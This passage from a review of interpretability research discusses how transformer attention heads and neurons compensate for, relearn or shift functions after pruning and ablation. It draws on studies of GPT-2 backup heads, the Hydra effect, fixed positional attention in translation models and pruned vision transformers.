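A head's score is the average size of the change in the loss L when its mask changes slightly. The score uses absolute values because a head that helps with some sentences and harms others would otherwise score close to zero. Pruning the lowest-scoring heads first removed 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's, with no noticeable drop in performance. Pruning more heads caused performance to drop sharply.

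The encoder alone tolerated more pruning. With only a fifth of the encoder's heads, the model still reached a BLEU score of around 30, about 6 points below the full model. Voita and colleagues also kept about a fifth of the encoder heads in their WMT model (10 of 48) and lost only 0.15 points. The gap suggests that retraining did much to keep the pruned encoders usable, but it doesn't measure the benefit exactly because the two models also differ in size, target language and pruning method.

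However, Michel and colleagues measured only the final score, and a stable score is not evidence of self-repair. Researchers have to measure the other heads before and after the removal to detect self-repair.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying how the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences such as this one:

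*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The measure of performance is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is a token's score before the final softmax. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit, a group of 26 heads that carry out the task together. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Three "name mover" heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Each name mover promotes almost any name it attends to.

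When the researchers ablated the name movers, the model could still do the task because other heads in late layers, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the right name. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information but removes the information about which name is repeated.

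In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much backup heads compensate when name movers are ablated. On their test sentences, the full model favoured the right name by 2.57 logits, and ablating all three name movers lowered this only to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight backup heads to the logits, excluding any effect through later parts of the model, rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

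To check whether this rise protected the task, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again but held the backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. The correct name's advantage fell by a further 0.57 logits. This was about half of the 1.11 logits the backups had gained, so other parts of the model may have compensated for the freeze.

The backup heads also responded specifically to the loss of the name movers. The researchers ranked all remaining heads by how much more their ablation mattered after the name movers were removed. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. When the researchers instead removed sets of three other heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, this fell to 40%, which is no better than chance. A general disturbance therefore does not explain why these particular heads respond.

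These backup heads already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model, so they don't just wait for a failure, as their name suggests. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also saw backup heads copying names in ordinary text. Ablation made the heads use an ability that was already in their weights.

### The Hydra effect

The same thing happens between whole layers of a larger model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation) and measured how much every other layer contributed directly to the model's preferred answer.

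In the main example in "The Hydra Effect", ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while most other attention layers stayed almost the same. The effect is named after the monster of Greek myth that grows new heads when one is cut off.

Late feed-forward layers also compensated for the ablation. They often lower the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, both responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them changed with depth, and when the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from feed-forward layers rather than attention heads.

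One possible cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop substitutes. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary, because their model was trained without it. Random removal could still encourage substitutes in other models. In the 2019 translation experiments, for example, the gates switched heads off at random for part of the training, much as dropout would.

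### When there is less to suppress

Compensation can also come from a head that does less. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined head 10.7 of the same small GPT-2. If earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts predict "love" again, and head 10.7 lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on predictions in general web text.

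In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers promote "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses it. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, and head 10.7 subtracts less from its logit. This restores part of the lost logit, although no head has taken on a new function. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in this task to head 10.7 and one similar head. Backup heads, which work differently, supplied much of the rest.

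The suppressing heads also attend about equally to both names once the name movers' signal is missing from their input, according to the summary of those experiments in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026). Head 10.7 would still be following the same rule, attending to whatever the model is predicting, but the prediction would be different. Someone who labelled heads by where they attend might wrongly conclude that it had lost its function.

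### How complete is self-repair?

Rushing and Nanda moved from single tasks to ordinary text. They ablated individual heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, in most cases on a million tokens, and used this measure:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation. ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose the head contributed 0.5 to the logit and the ablation removes all of it, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Complete repair would give 0.5, and no repair would give 0.

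Rushing and Nanda found that many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model they tested, but on average it was incomplete. For the same head, the rest of the model restored almost nothing on some tokens and overcompensated on others, so that the correct token scored higher without the head than with it. For some heads, the size of the direct effect barely predicted how much the logit changed when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain all this.

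Their most surprising result was that self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models. These models run the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel, so only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits come after a last-layer head.

The cause was the normalisation. It divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the length of the vector, and removing a head usually makes the vector shorter. If S′ is the value after the ablation, then for a last-layer head

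Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than a third of the loss without any change in the other heads.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They called this figure a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to obtain it. Pruning a head without retraining is the same as zero-ablating it, which can shrink the residual stream more than other ablation methods do. Some of a pruned model's apparent robustness may therefore come from normalisation rescaling the residual stream.

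They also found single neurons in the last feed-forward layer that work like the suppressing heads. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron no longer subtracts. A few such neurons often accounted for a large share of the repair, though which neurons mattered varied from text to text.

Normalisation does not explain most of the backup heads' growth in importance. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation factors at their original values, about 80% of that growth remained, and the method separated backup heads from other heads even more clearly.

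### A reaction, or a fixed relationship?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair is not a response to failure, although the phrase "take over" implies that it is. An ablation compares only two states, with a part and without it, so it cannot distinguish another component that switches on after the loss from one that always varies in proportion to its input.

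They therefore changed a signal gradually. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers set the strength of this signal, λ, to values between 1 (the ordinary signal) and −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict), with no true–false difference at 0. They then measured how much other components supported the right verdict. A component that switched on after a failure would show a flat line followed by a rise. Instead, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

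E(λ) = own + γλ

As an invented example, suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −0.8. In the intact model (λ = 1), the component contributes −0.3, which counts against the right verdict. With the signal removed (λ = 0), it contributes 0.5, which counts toward the right verdict. In an ordinary ablation study, the component would appear to have compensated for the loss, although its contribution is the same linear function of λ in both cases.

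Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. In the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

Gong and colleagues' results fit this account in one respect, because the backups' response grew step by step as more name movers were removed. But three of the ten heads did not follow this trend, and the main experiments cover only true-or-false verdicts. The account also does not explain why training produces components that oppose one another.

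Such opposition is also common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of open models, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and that this correction grows with the previous layer's output. Weakening one layer in such a model also weakens the next layer's correction. This cannot fully explain self-repair, however, because GPT-2 lacks the pattern between adjacent layers and still repairs itself.

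### Larger models repair less

Larger models are not necessarily better at self-repair. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models on the task with two names. In each model, they ablated heads that retrieve the right name until the removed contribution was about 0.8 logits. They then repeated the ablation while holding the responding heads at their ordinary outputs. The table shows the drop in the right name's advantage, in logits.

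| Model size (parameters) | Contribution removed | Loss with all responses allowed | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
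| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models recovered completely and even gained slightly, so their losses are negative. In the three largest, more than half of the removed contribution was missing from the final result. Their backup heads offset only part of the damage, though holding those heads fixed made the loss bigger in every case. The suppressing heads could also restore less by weakening, because in the intact 12-billion-parameter model they subtracted only 0.2 logits from the right name's advantage, compared with about 1.1 in the 410-million-parameter model.

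Gupta and colleagues also removed half of the heads from each model, as structural pruning would, but spared the suppressing heads. When they chose the removed half to include many of the name-retrieving heads, the rest of the network still repaired some of the damage, and larger models again repaired less on average. These results all come from one type of sentence, so they do not show that larger models repair every function less well.

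### A pruned GPT-2 with no retraining

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, tested how pruning affects the circuit for the two names. They made 12 pruned versions of GPT-2 small, one for each combination of what they pruned (attention heads or feed-forward neurons), how they chose what to remove (smallest weights or at random) and how much they removed (30%, 50% or 70%). They did not update any weights afterwards.

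The next table covers the versions with 30% removed. The last two columns give the direct contributions of the name movers and their backups as percentages of their values in the full model. A negative value means that the heads now favour the wrong name.

| What was removed | Right name preferred | Name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Heads with the smallest weights | 51.4% | 9.2% | −2.2% |
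| Random heads | 36.4% | −8.9% | −59.8% |
| Neurons with the smallest weights | 17.7% | −30.8% | −119.9% |
| Random neurons | 35.6% | −8.5% | −44.0% |

Faumi and Sumanathilaka distinguish two kinds of failure, one of which they call "zeroing". When they removed at least half of the heads, chosen by weight size, they removed both the name movers and the backups. The remaining heads did not take over the task. Accuracy was 45.7% with half of the heads removed and 47.9% with 70% removed, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two names.

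The other kind, "inversion", was strongest when they removed 30% of the neurons by weight size. All 26 heads of the circuit remained with their weights unchanged, but the model chose the wrong name more than 80% of the time. The name movers still copied whatever they attended to, but they now attended to the wrong name. Head 9.6 gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and only 5% to the correct one.

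The paper attributes this to the loss of the largest neurons, which supposedly encode names and positions. That does not match its description of the method, in which the neurons with the smallest weights were removed first. Whether or not the explanation is right, the shift in attention must come from the heads' input, because nothing else about the heads had changed.

Removing random heads had a similar but weaker effect. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that random removal also takes out early heads that detect the repeated name, leaving the surviving name movers without the information they need. A surviving head's contribution can therefore change because the head starts to make mistakes, even if it takes over none of the removed heads' work.

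The study used one small model, one random seed and 300 sentences built from templates. Using a single seed especially weakens the results for the randomly pruned versions, because another draw would remove different heads and might spare the important ones. The researchers also tested the 12 versions on a second task, in which the model is given a year and has to complete a later one. On that task, the measured effect of head 9.1 grew after pruning, which they interpreted as compensation. But the head may have mattered more only because its alternatives were gone.

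### What immediate changes could mean for drift

Some of the drift in head function reported in 2019 could have occurred without any learning, because pruning changes the input to heads in later layers. The suppressing heads and the misdirected name movers in GPT-2 show that a change in input alone can change where a head attends.

First-layer heads are an exception because they receive the token vectors before any other head has acted on them, so pruning alone cannot change their attention. If one of the drifting positional heads was in the first layer, training must have changed either its weights or the token vectors.

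For heads in later layers, the evidence on self-repair is suggestive at most. It comes from decoder-only models and mainly concerns late heads that write directly to the next-token prediction, and a translation encoder has no such heads. It may not extend to positional heads either, since Rushing and Nanda informally observe that the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token heads. Their observation is about whether other heads replace a lost positional head, whereas the 2019 remark describes positional heads that gained a function, which none of these studies tested for.

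Researchers could separate the two kinds of change in the translation model with a simple comparison. They could switch off the pruned heads in the original encoder, then label the remaining heads without further training. If a positional head tracked a dependency relation in this version but not in the full model, it would have changed only because its input had. A head that tracked the relation only after further training would have needed to learn it. Without that training, the model would probably translate badly, judging by the results of Michel and colleagues, but its attention weights would be just as easy to measure.

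## What happens to functions when other models are retrained after removal?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2019 drift in translation models or current language models. Baan and colleagues came closest with their summarisation model, but their syntax score did not measure attention to dependency relations. They also pruned the encoder and decoder together, removing 20 of the 32 encoder heads and 14 of the 32 decoder–encoder heads, so functions could have moved between the two.

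*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* compares a language model's heads before and after pruning. In the full model, heads with very concentrated attention agreed with one another much more on memorised text than on other text, and pruning narrowed this difference. But pruning also left fewer heads above the threshold for inclusion in the comparison. The researchers have not yet worked out how much of the narrowing reflects a real change in the surviving heads, a problem that also affects the 2019 chart.

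The nearest evidence therefore comes from models that lost something other than heads, or that never had flexible heads to begin with.

### Neurons that regained a removed concept

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed one ability from a model and tracked it through retraining. They worked with individual neurons, not attention heads. A neuron produces a single number for each token, so it can respond to a certain kind of word, but unlike an attention head, it doesn't determine which other tokens to take information from.

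They used three small language models: DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model to recognise the names of people, places and organisations. Then they ranked all its neurons by how differently each responded to location names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. Finally, they retrained the model on the same task for eight epochs, or passes through the training data.

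The table shows the F1 score for all types of name, averaged over three runs. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the names and labels few other words by mistake.

| Model and neurons removed | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
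| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs. In one run, its score on location names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and was back at 0.941 after two epochs.

In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did far more damage than removing the location neurons, so the location neurons cannot have been especially important for the task. Without the same comparison for DistilBERT, we can't tell how much of its collapse came from losing location neurons in particular and how much from losing half of its neurons.

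The retraining data also contained labelled location names, so the models were being taught the concept again. This makes the recovery less surprising, but it also makes the experiment more like the 2019 experiment, where training on translation data kept rewarding correct verb endings throughout pruning.

### Which neurons regained it?

Before pruning, the last layer of DistilBERT had the largest share of the neurons that responded most distinctively to location names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest, at 20%. In DistilGPT2, the last layer's share fell from 26% to 8%, and layer 5 then had the largest, at 21%. In GPT-2, these neurons were spread fairly evenly over most of the layers after retraining. Lo and colleagues concluded that the removed concept moves to earlier layers.

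The pruning itself explains part of this shift. In both smaller models, the last layer lost more neurons than any other, so it had fewer left to regain the concept. The neurons that remained there were still strong. When Lo and colleagues repeated the DistilBERT experiment with the names of people, the last layer still had the highest average rank after retraining, 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for each of the two layers before it.

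Lo and colleagues also compared the five words each neuron responded to most strongly before pruning and after retraining. In DistilBERT, neurons that regained the concept tended to have responded to similar words from the start, and they suggest that these neurons were "primed" to relearn it. This resembles the hypothesis that positional heads can pick up syntax more easily because they already attend to many related words. But a high similarity score could also mean that a neuron hardly changed. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had high similarity scores whether or not they regained the concept, and Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link between the two.

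One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT shows how old and new concepts can mix. The table lists its five strongest words at each stage.

| Stage | Strongest words |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1970, Bronze, Administrative, Thoroughbred, Egyptian |
| After 2 epochs | Palestinian, Maltese, Egyptian, Venezuelan, Damascus |
| After 6 epochs | Maltese, Nuremberg, Malaysian, Nordic, Palestinian |
| After 8 epochs | Maltese, Malaysian, Bronze, Egyptian, Nordic |

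After six epochs, none of the original words remained in the top five, and the neuron seemed to have switched functions. Two epochs later, "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were back, alongside the new words. The 2019 chart also shows each pruned model at only one point in training, so a head with two colours might have had only one slightly earlier or later.

Five words are a small sample, and "Egyptian" was related to a place from the start. The neuron may therefore have begun with part of the function it seemed to acquire.

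The experiment makes it more plausible that the surviving parts of a model can learn to take over a removed function, since retraining restored a lost ability and some surviving neurons combined it with their earlier roles. It doesn't show that attention heads would do the same, because a head has to learn to match two words with each other, while a neuron only needs to respond to a new kind of word.

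### Encoders with positional heads from the start

In 2020, two research groups fixed heads to positional patterns before training, rather than pruning them afterward, so these heads could never track syntax. If such a model still translates well, either it doesn't need syntactic attention in those heads or other parts of the network handle syntax.

In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) fixed the attention patterns of seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer. Three heads each attended to a single token, either the current, previous or next one. Two covered more distant words, one to the left and one to the right. The last two covered the whole sentence, one with most weight near the end and the other near the start.

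The heads for wider context used weights that rise with the cube of the position. For the head that looks left, the weight on position j is

A(i, j) = (j + 1)³ / Σₖ (k + 1)³

where positions are counted from 0 and the sum runs over all positions from 0 to i − 2. If there are four words in that range, they receive weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64. These weights are the same for every sentence, whatever the words are. Training could still adjust what the heads passed on, because their value matrices remained trainable.

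The next table compares BLEU scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers. In the version with eight fixed heads, the last head always attended to the final token.

| Translation direction | Sentence pairs | 8 learned heads | 7 fixed, 1 learned | 8 fixed | Only 1 learned head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 24.64 | 23.87 |
| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.56 | 30.17 |
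| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 31.05 | 31.45 | 28.67 |
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 28.97 | 25.03 |

With 2.9 million sentence pairs, fixing all eight heads lowered the score by about 0.4 BLEU. With only 133,000 pairs, it raised the score by 1.6 to 2.8 BLEU, presumably because the model no longer had to learn the positional patterns from so little data. Even with 11.5 million pairs, a model with seven fixed heads and one learned head came within 0.6 BLEU of the ordinary model, both into and out of German.

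In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) went further and fixed all self-attention heads in the encoder and decoder. Each head's attention weights followed a bell curve centred on one position, with a weight of about 0.40 at the centre, 0.24 on either side and 0.05 two tokens away. The encoder heads were centred on the previous and the next token, and the decoder heads on the previous and the current one. Only the decoder–encoder heads could still learn where to attend.

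Replacing learned self-attention with fixed positional heads lowered the English–Romanian score only from 33.0 to 32.9. The loss was 0.5 points for English to German, with 4.5 million sentence pairs, and 1.2 for English to French, with 10.5 million. The positional heads were still useful, because the English–Romanian score dropped to 27.0 when You and colleagues removed self-attention altogether. Fixing both the self-attention and decoder–encoder heads lowered it to 25.5.

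### Where did the syntactic work go?

The decoder probably did some of the compensating. Raganato and colleagues took their models with seven fixed heads and switched off the one learned head in every encoder layer, without retraining. For translation between English and German, this lowered BLEU by 2.2 to 4.1 points when the decoder had one layer, but only 0.6 to 0.8 when it had six. They suggest that a stronger decoder can make up for what the encoder no longer provides. Voita and colleagues had frozen their decoder to prevent this kind of shift.

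Raganato and colleagues also tested subject–verb agreement in English-to-German translation. They gave each model a correct translation and a version with the wrong verb form, and counted how often it scored the correct one higher. With six decoder layers, they saw no difference between the ordinary model, the model with seven fixed heads, and the same model with its learned heads switched off, which left only positional attention in the encoder.

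With a one-layer decoder, switching off the learned heads lowered agreement accuracy. But the drop was no larger than from switching off one of the fixed heads for nearby words, so it probably reflects worse translation in general rather than the loss of a special ability to find subjects.

The learned heads seem to have mattered more for word meaning. On a German–English test of words with several possible translations, switching these heads off lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.6%, even with a six-layer decoder. So when only one head per layer could learn, it didn't just replace all the missing syntactic heads.

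Feed-forward networks may also compensate for the loss of learned attention, as You et al. concluded after removing all of these networks from models with four encoder and four decoder layers. The removal lowered BLEU by 1.8 in the ordinary model and by 3.2 in the model with fixed attention. But these networks can only make better use of what the heads deliver, so with fixed heads, information about a distant subject still has to reach the verb step by step through successive layers.

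This indirect route seems to have limits. You et al. also measured subject–verb agreement, and accuracy fell from 87.5% in the ordinary model to 85.8% with fixed self-attention. The gap grew with the distance between subject and verb. Their decoder's self-attention was fixed too, so it was less able to take over than Raganato et al.'s decoder. This might explain why only You et al. found a drop, but the two groups also used different patterns and training data.

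The models in these experiments learned a different division of labour from the beginning, so no head lost a function. The experiments show that an encoder can do without syntactic heads if the rest of the network can adapt. In the 2019 experiments, the decoder could not adapt, which probably put more pressure on the surviving encoder heads to preserve syntactic information. The retraining results therefore don't contradict the reported drift, but they show that a translation model can keep its quality without that drift.

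### Does it matter which heads survive?

If every function belonged to one head and fine-tuning could not move it, models that kept different heads should end up with very different abilities, however long they were trained.

In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) examined whether the roles that researchers have assigned to heads help in deciding which ones to prune, and concluded that these roles are not a strong guide. They also found that the remaining heads compensated roughly equally for the pruned ones during fine-tuning.

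If the translation encoder behaved in the same way, drift would consist of many small changes rather than one head taking over another's function. Positional heads start closest to the syntactic threshold, so an even spread of compensation could produce the result Voita and colleagues reported, even if no positional head had a special role in the recovery.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, looked for small networks inside BERT that perform as well as the whole. They found some, but even the worst networks they obtained by removing whole components, such as heads, remained highly trainable. Meaningful attention patterns did not explain why the good networks performed well. This counts against the idea that a pruned model works only if it keeps the heads with recognisable functions.

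*Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026) compares two ways of pruning BERT and measures how different the surviving heads can be. The first method groups heads by the similarity of their attention patterns, keeps one head from each group and then fine-tunes the model for three epochs. The second is a version of Li, Cotterell and Sachan's differentiable subset pruning that trains the weights and selects the heads at the same time. The task was to sort film reviews into five grades of sentiment, on which the full model scored 53.6%.

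| Heads kept (of 144) | Heads that both methods kept | Overlap expected by chance | Accuracy, grouping method | Accuracy, subset pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 36 | about 33 | 52.7% | 51.0% |
| 26 | 11 | about 5 | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The overlaps come from one representative run and the accuracies from ten. With 69 heads, the two methods' selections overlapped barely more than two random selections would, yet their accuracies differed by less than two points. Retraining seems to have mattered more than the exact selection. Two other methods that did not retrain the model after removing heads reached only about 38% accuracy with the same number of heads as in the second row. They also chose their heads differently, so retraining may not account for the whole gap.

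Livertovsky and colleagues did not measure what the surviving heads do. Two different selections of heads can both work either because the heads learn new functions during fine-tuning or because the full model already contains several heads for each function. Distinguishing between these explanations requires preventing the heads from learning, which a study of image models did.

### Vision heads with frozen weights

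Książek and colleagues examined which kinds of heads survive pruning in DINOv2, which divides a picture into square patches and treats them as tokens. To see what a head does, they drew a map of its attention. They treated the patches as points in a network, connected more strongly the more attention the head pays from one to the other, and looked for values x that keep this sum small:

½ Σ A(m, n) · (xₘ − xₙ)²

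Here A(m, n) is the average of the attention weights in the two directions between patches m and n. Strongly connected patches must receive similar values to keep the sum small. Książek and colleagues excluded the trivial solution, in which all values are equal, and displayed the three best remaining solutions as red, green and blue. Patches that a head connects strongly then have similar colours.

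The maps showed three types of head. "Convolutional" heads, all in early layers, produce horizontal or vertical stripes, which means they group patches by row or column. "Router" heads produce an almost uniform map with a few isolated patches that stand out. The researchers suspect these patches collect and distribute information about the whole image. The remaining heads trace the outlines and parts of objects.

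The heads that survived most often included all three types, but in the smaller of the two models, no convolutional heads survived when Książek and colleagues kept only 6 or 12 of the 72 heads. Row and column patterns are the closest equivalent in an image to the fixed distances of positional heads, which were among the last heads left in the translation and summarisation models. Positional heads may therefore not persist in the same way with other kinds of data.

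Książek and colleagues retrained the pruned models in two ways: fine-tuning, which trained the model to predict the correct label for each image, and distillation, which trained it to reproduce the full model's internal outputs. They repeated each procedure with three random seeds, always starting from the same trained DINOv2, so the same layer and index refer to the same head in every run.

The next table shows how many heads were common to all three runs when each run kept 24. The counts differ slightly between the paper's main text and its appendix. Accuracy is measured on ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

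| Model | Retraining | Shared by all runs, main text | Shared by all runs, appendix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (72 heads) | Fine-tuning | 18 | 19 | 74.8% |
| Small (72 heads) | Distillation | 14 | 14 | 77.1% |
| Large (144 heads) | Fine-tuning | 20 | 20 | 74.8% |
| Large (144 heads) | Distillation | 2 | 4 | 80.6% |

The discrepancies don't affect the conclusion. In the large model, the runs agreed on most heads after fine-tuning and on very few after distillation. In the small model, the gap was much narrower. Three random choices of 24 heads would share about three heads in the small model and fewer than one in the large model, so even the lowest counts are above chance.

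The distilled large model's three runs had at most four heads in common, but their accuracies differed by only about a point. When Książek and colleagues chose the 24 heads at random, accuracy was about 73%. Many different selections can therefore work well, although a random one usually does not.

Książek and colleagues kept the query, key and value weights frozen in all their ImageNet experiments, so the heads in these runs could not have learned to look for anything new. Such different selections of heads must have succeeded because the original heads overlapped and the rest of the network changed. The same could be true of the BERT models that kept different heads, so their similar accuracy is not evidence that their heads drifted to new functions.

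However, many heads attended somewhat differently after pruning and retraining, even though their own query and key weights were frozen. Książek and colleagues compared the surviving heads' attention maps in the full and pruned models, using an overlap measure that equals 1 if the underlying patterns are the same. The median was 0.73 in the small model and 0.59 in the large one. The cause must be the heads' input, which changed because earlier heads were missing and training had adjusted other parts, such as the feed-forward networks.

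Some of the lowest overlaps belong to router heads, whose nearly uniform maps make the comparison unreliable. The maps also ignore the direction of attention, so a head that attends from verbs to subjects would look the same as one that does the reverse. Even so, the heads' attention shifted during further training although the heads themselves could not learn. The translation encoder in the 2019 observation was also trained further, so one of its positional heads could have started to track subjects because training had changed the vectors it received, while its own weights stayed nearly the same.

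Książek and colleagues did let the heads change when they fine-tuned the small model on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. The best settings they found left all the weights trainable. With 24 heads, this model reached 87.6% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for the full model. Its heads could have taken on new functions during fine-tuning, but whether any did is unknown because the published comparison of heads before and after pruning covers only the ImageNet models.

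## Do attention heads have fixed, specialised functions?

A function can move from one head to another only if a head already had it. Experiments on trained models often find heads that seem to have a single function, but some of these heads turn out to have more than one when tested on a wider range of text. Studies that follow a model through training find that a function can stay the same while the heads that perform it change. These findings suggest different views of what a head is, which lead to different predictions about pruning.

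### Heads that seem to have one function

Kadem and Zheng (2026) reviewed experiments that intervene on heads and concluded that heads do specialise. The best support comes from experiments in which changing a few heads affects one ability but not others. For example, removing induction heads impairs a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt but leaves its other abilities intact. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the head attends to "B" and makes it more likely to come next.

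The review also describes work by Basile and colleagues (2025), who labelled heads by the words their outputs promote. Ablating the heads labelled "country" lowered accuracy on geography questions but not on other kinds. Suppressing 32 heads linked to toxic language cut toxic output by 34% to 51%, far more than suppressing random heads. These results show that some abilities depend much more on certain heads than on others. Those heads may also have other functions, because each experiment tested only a few abilities.

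The review is less reliable on the 2019 translation study. It places positional heads among the least important, but Voita and colleagues found that the positional heads were largely the same ones that ranked highest in importance.

A head with one simple function should be easy to describe, and Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tested this by trying to replace heads with short computer programs. They recorded the attention weights of every head in four language models on simple children's stories. They then gave a summary of each head's weights to another language model, which wrote a Python function to predict the weights from the text alone. This produced 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150. To score a program, they compared its predicted weights Â with the head's real weights A:

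IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

The sums run over all pairs of tokens, and a perfect match scores 1. Hayes and colleagues then searched the whole collection for the program that best matched each head. In Llama-3B, the best programs scored 79% on average. The paper's main text and appendix give different averages for GPT-2 (69% or 61%) and TinyLlama (74% or 67%).

Next, they replaced the heads' own attention weights with programs, starting with the best matches. The programs determined only where a head attended, not what it passed on. With a quarter of the heads replaced (36 in GPT-2, 176 in TinyLlama and 168 in Llama-3B), perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not clearly lower accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions.

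However, many of the heads that are easiest to replace are attention sinks, which a model may hardly need. In TinyLlama, deleting heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did, until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. On the multiple-choice questions, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results in GPT-2 up to about half the heads. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that the programs captured something useful, because replacing heads raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested.

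A head can also match a program well and still have a second function. Take the invented head from earlier that attends to the previous token for 988 of 1,000 tokens and to a more distant subject for the other 12. If it puts all its weight on one token each time, a program that always chooses the previous token scores 988/1,012, or about 98%. Even if the head found every subject in the text, the same program would score 88%. A study of this kind could therefore miss the change that Voita and colleagues described.

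For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best-fitting program was written for a different head. Many heads seem to share simple functions, so a head can have a clear function without being the only one that has it. The programs fitted BERT worst, and BERT's heads, like those of a translation encoder, can attend in both directions.

### Heads with several functions

Most labels for heads come from a particular test, such as a set of sentences with two names. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead studied heads in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 using an Anthropic tool, also called HeadVis, that displays what a head attends to across a broad sample of text.

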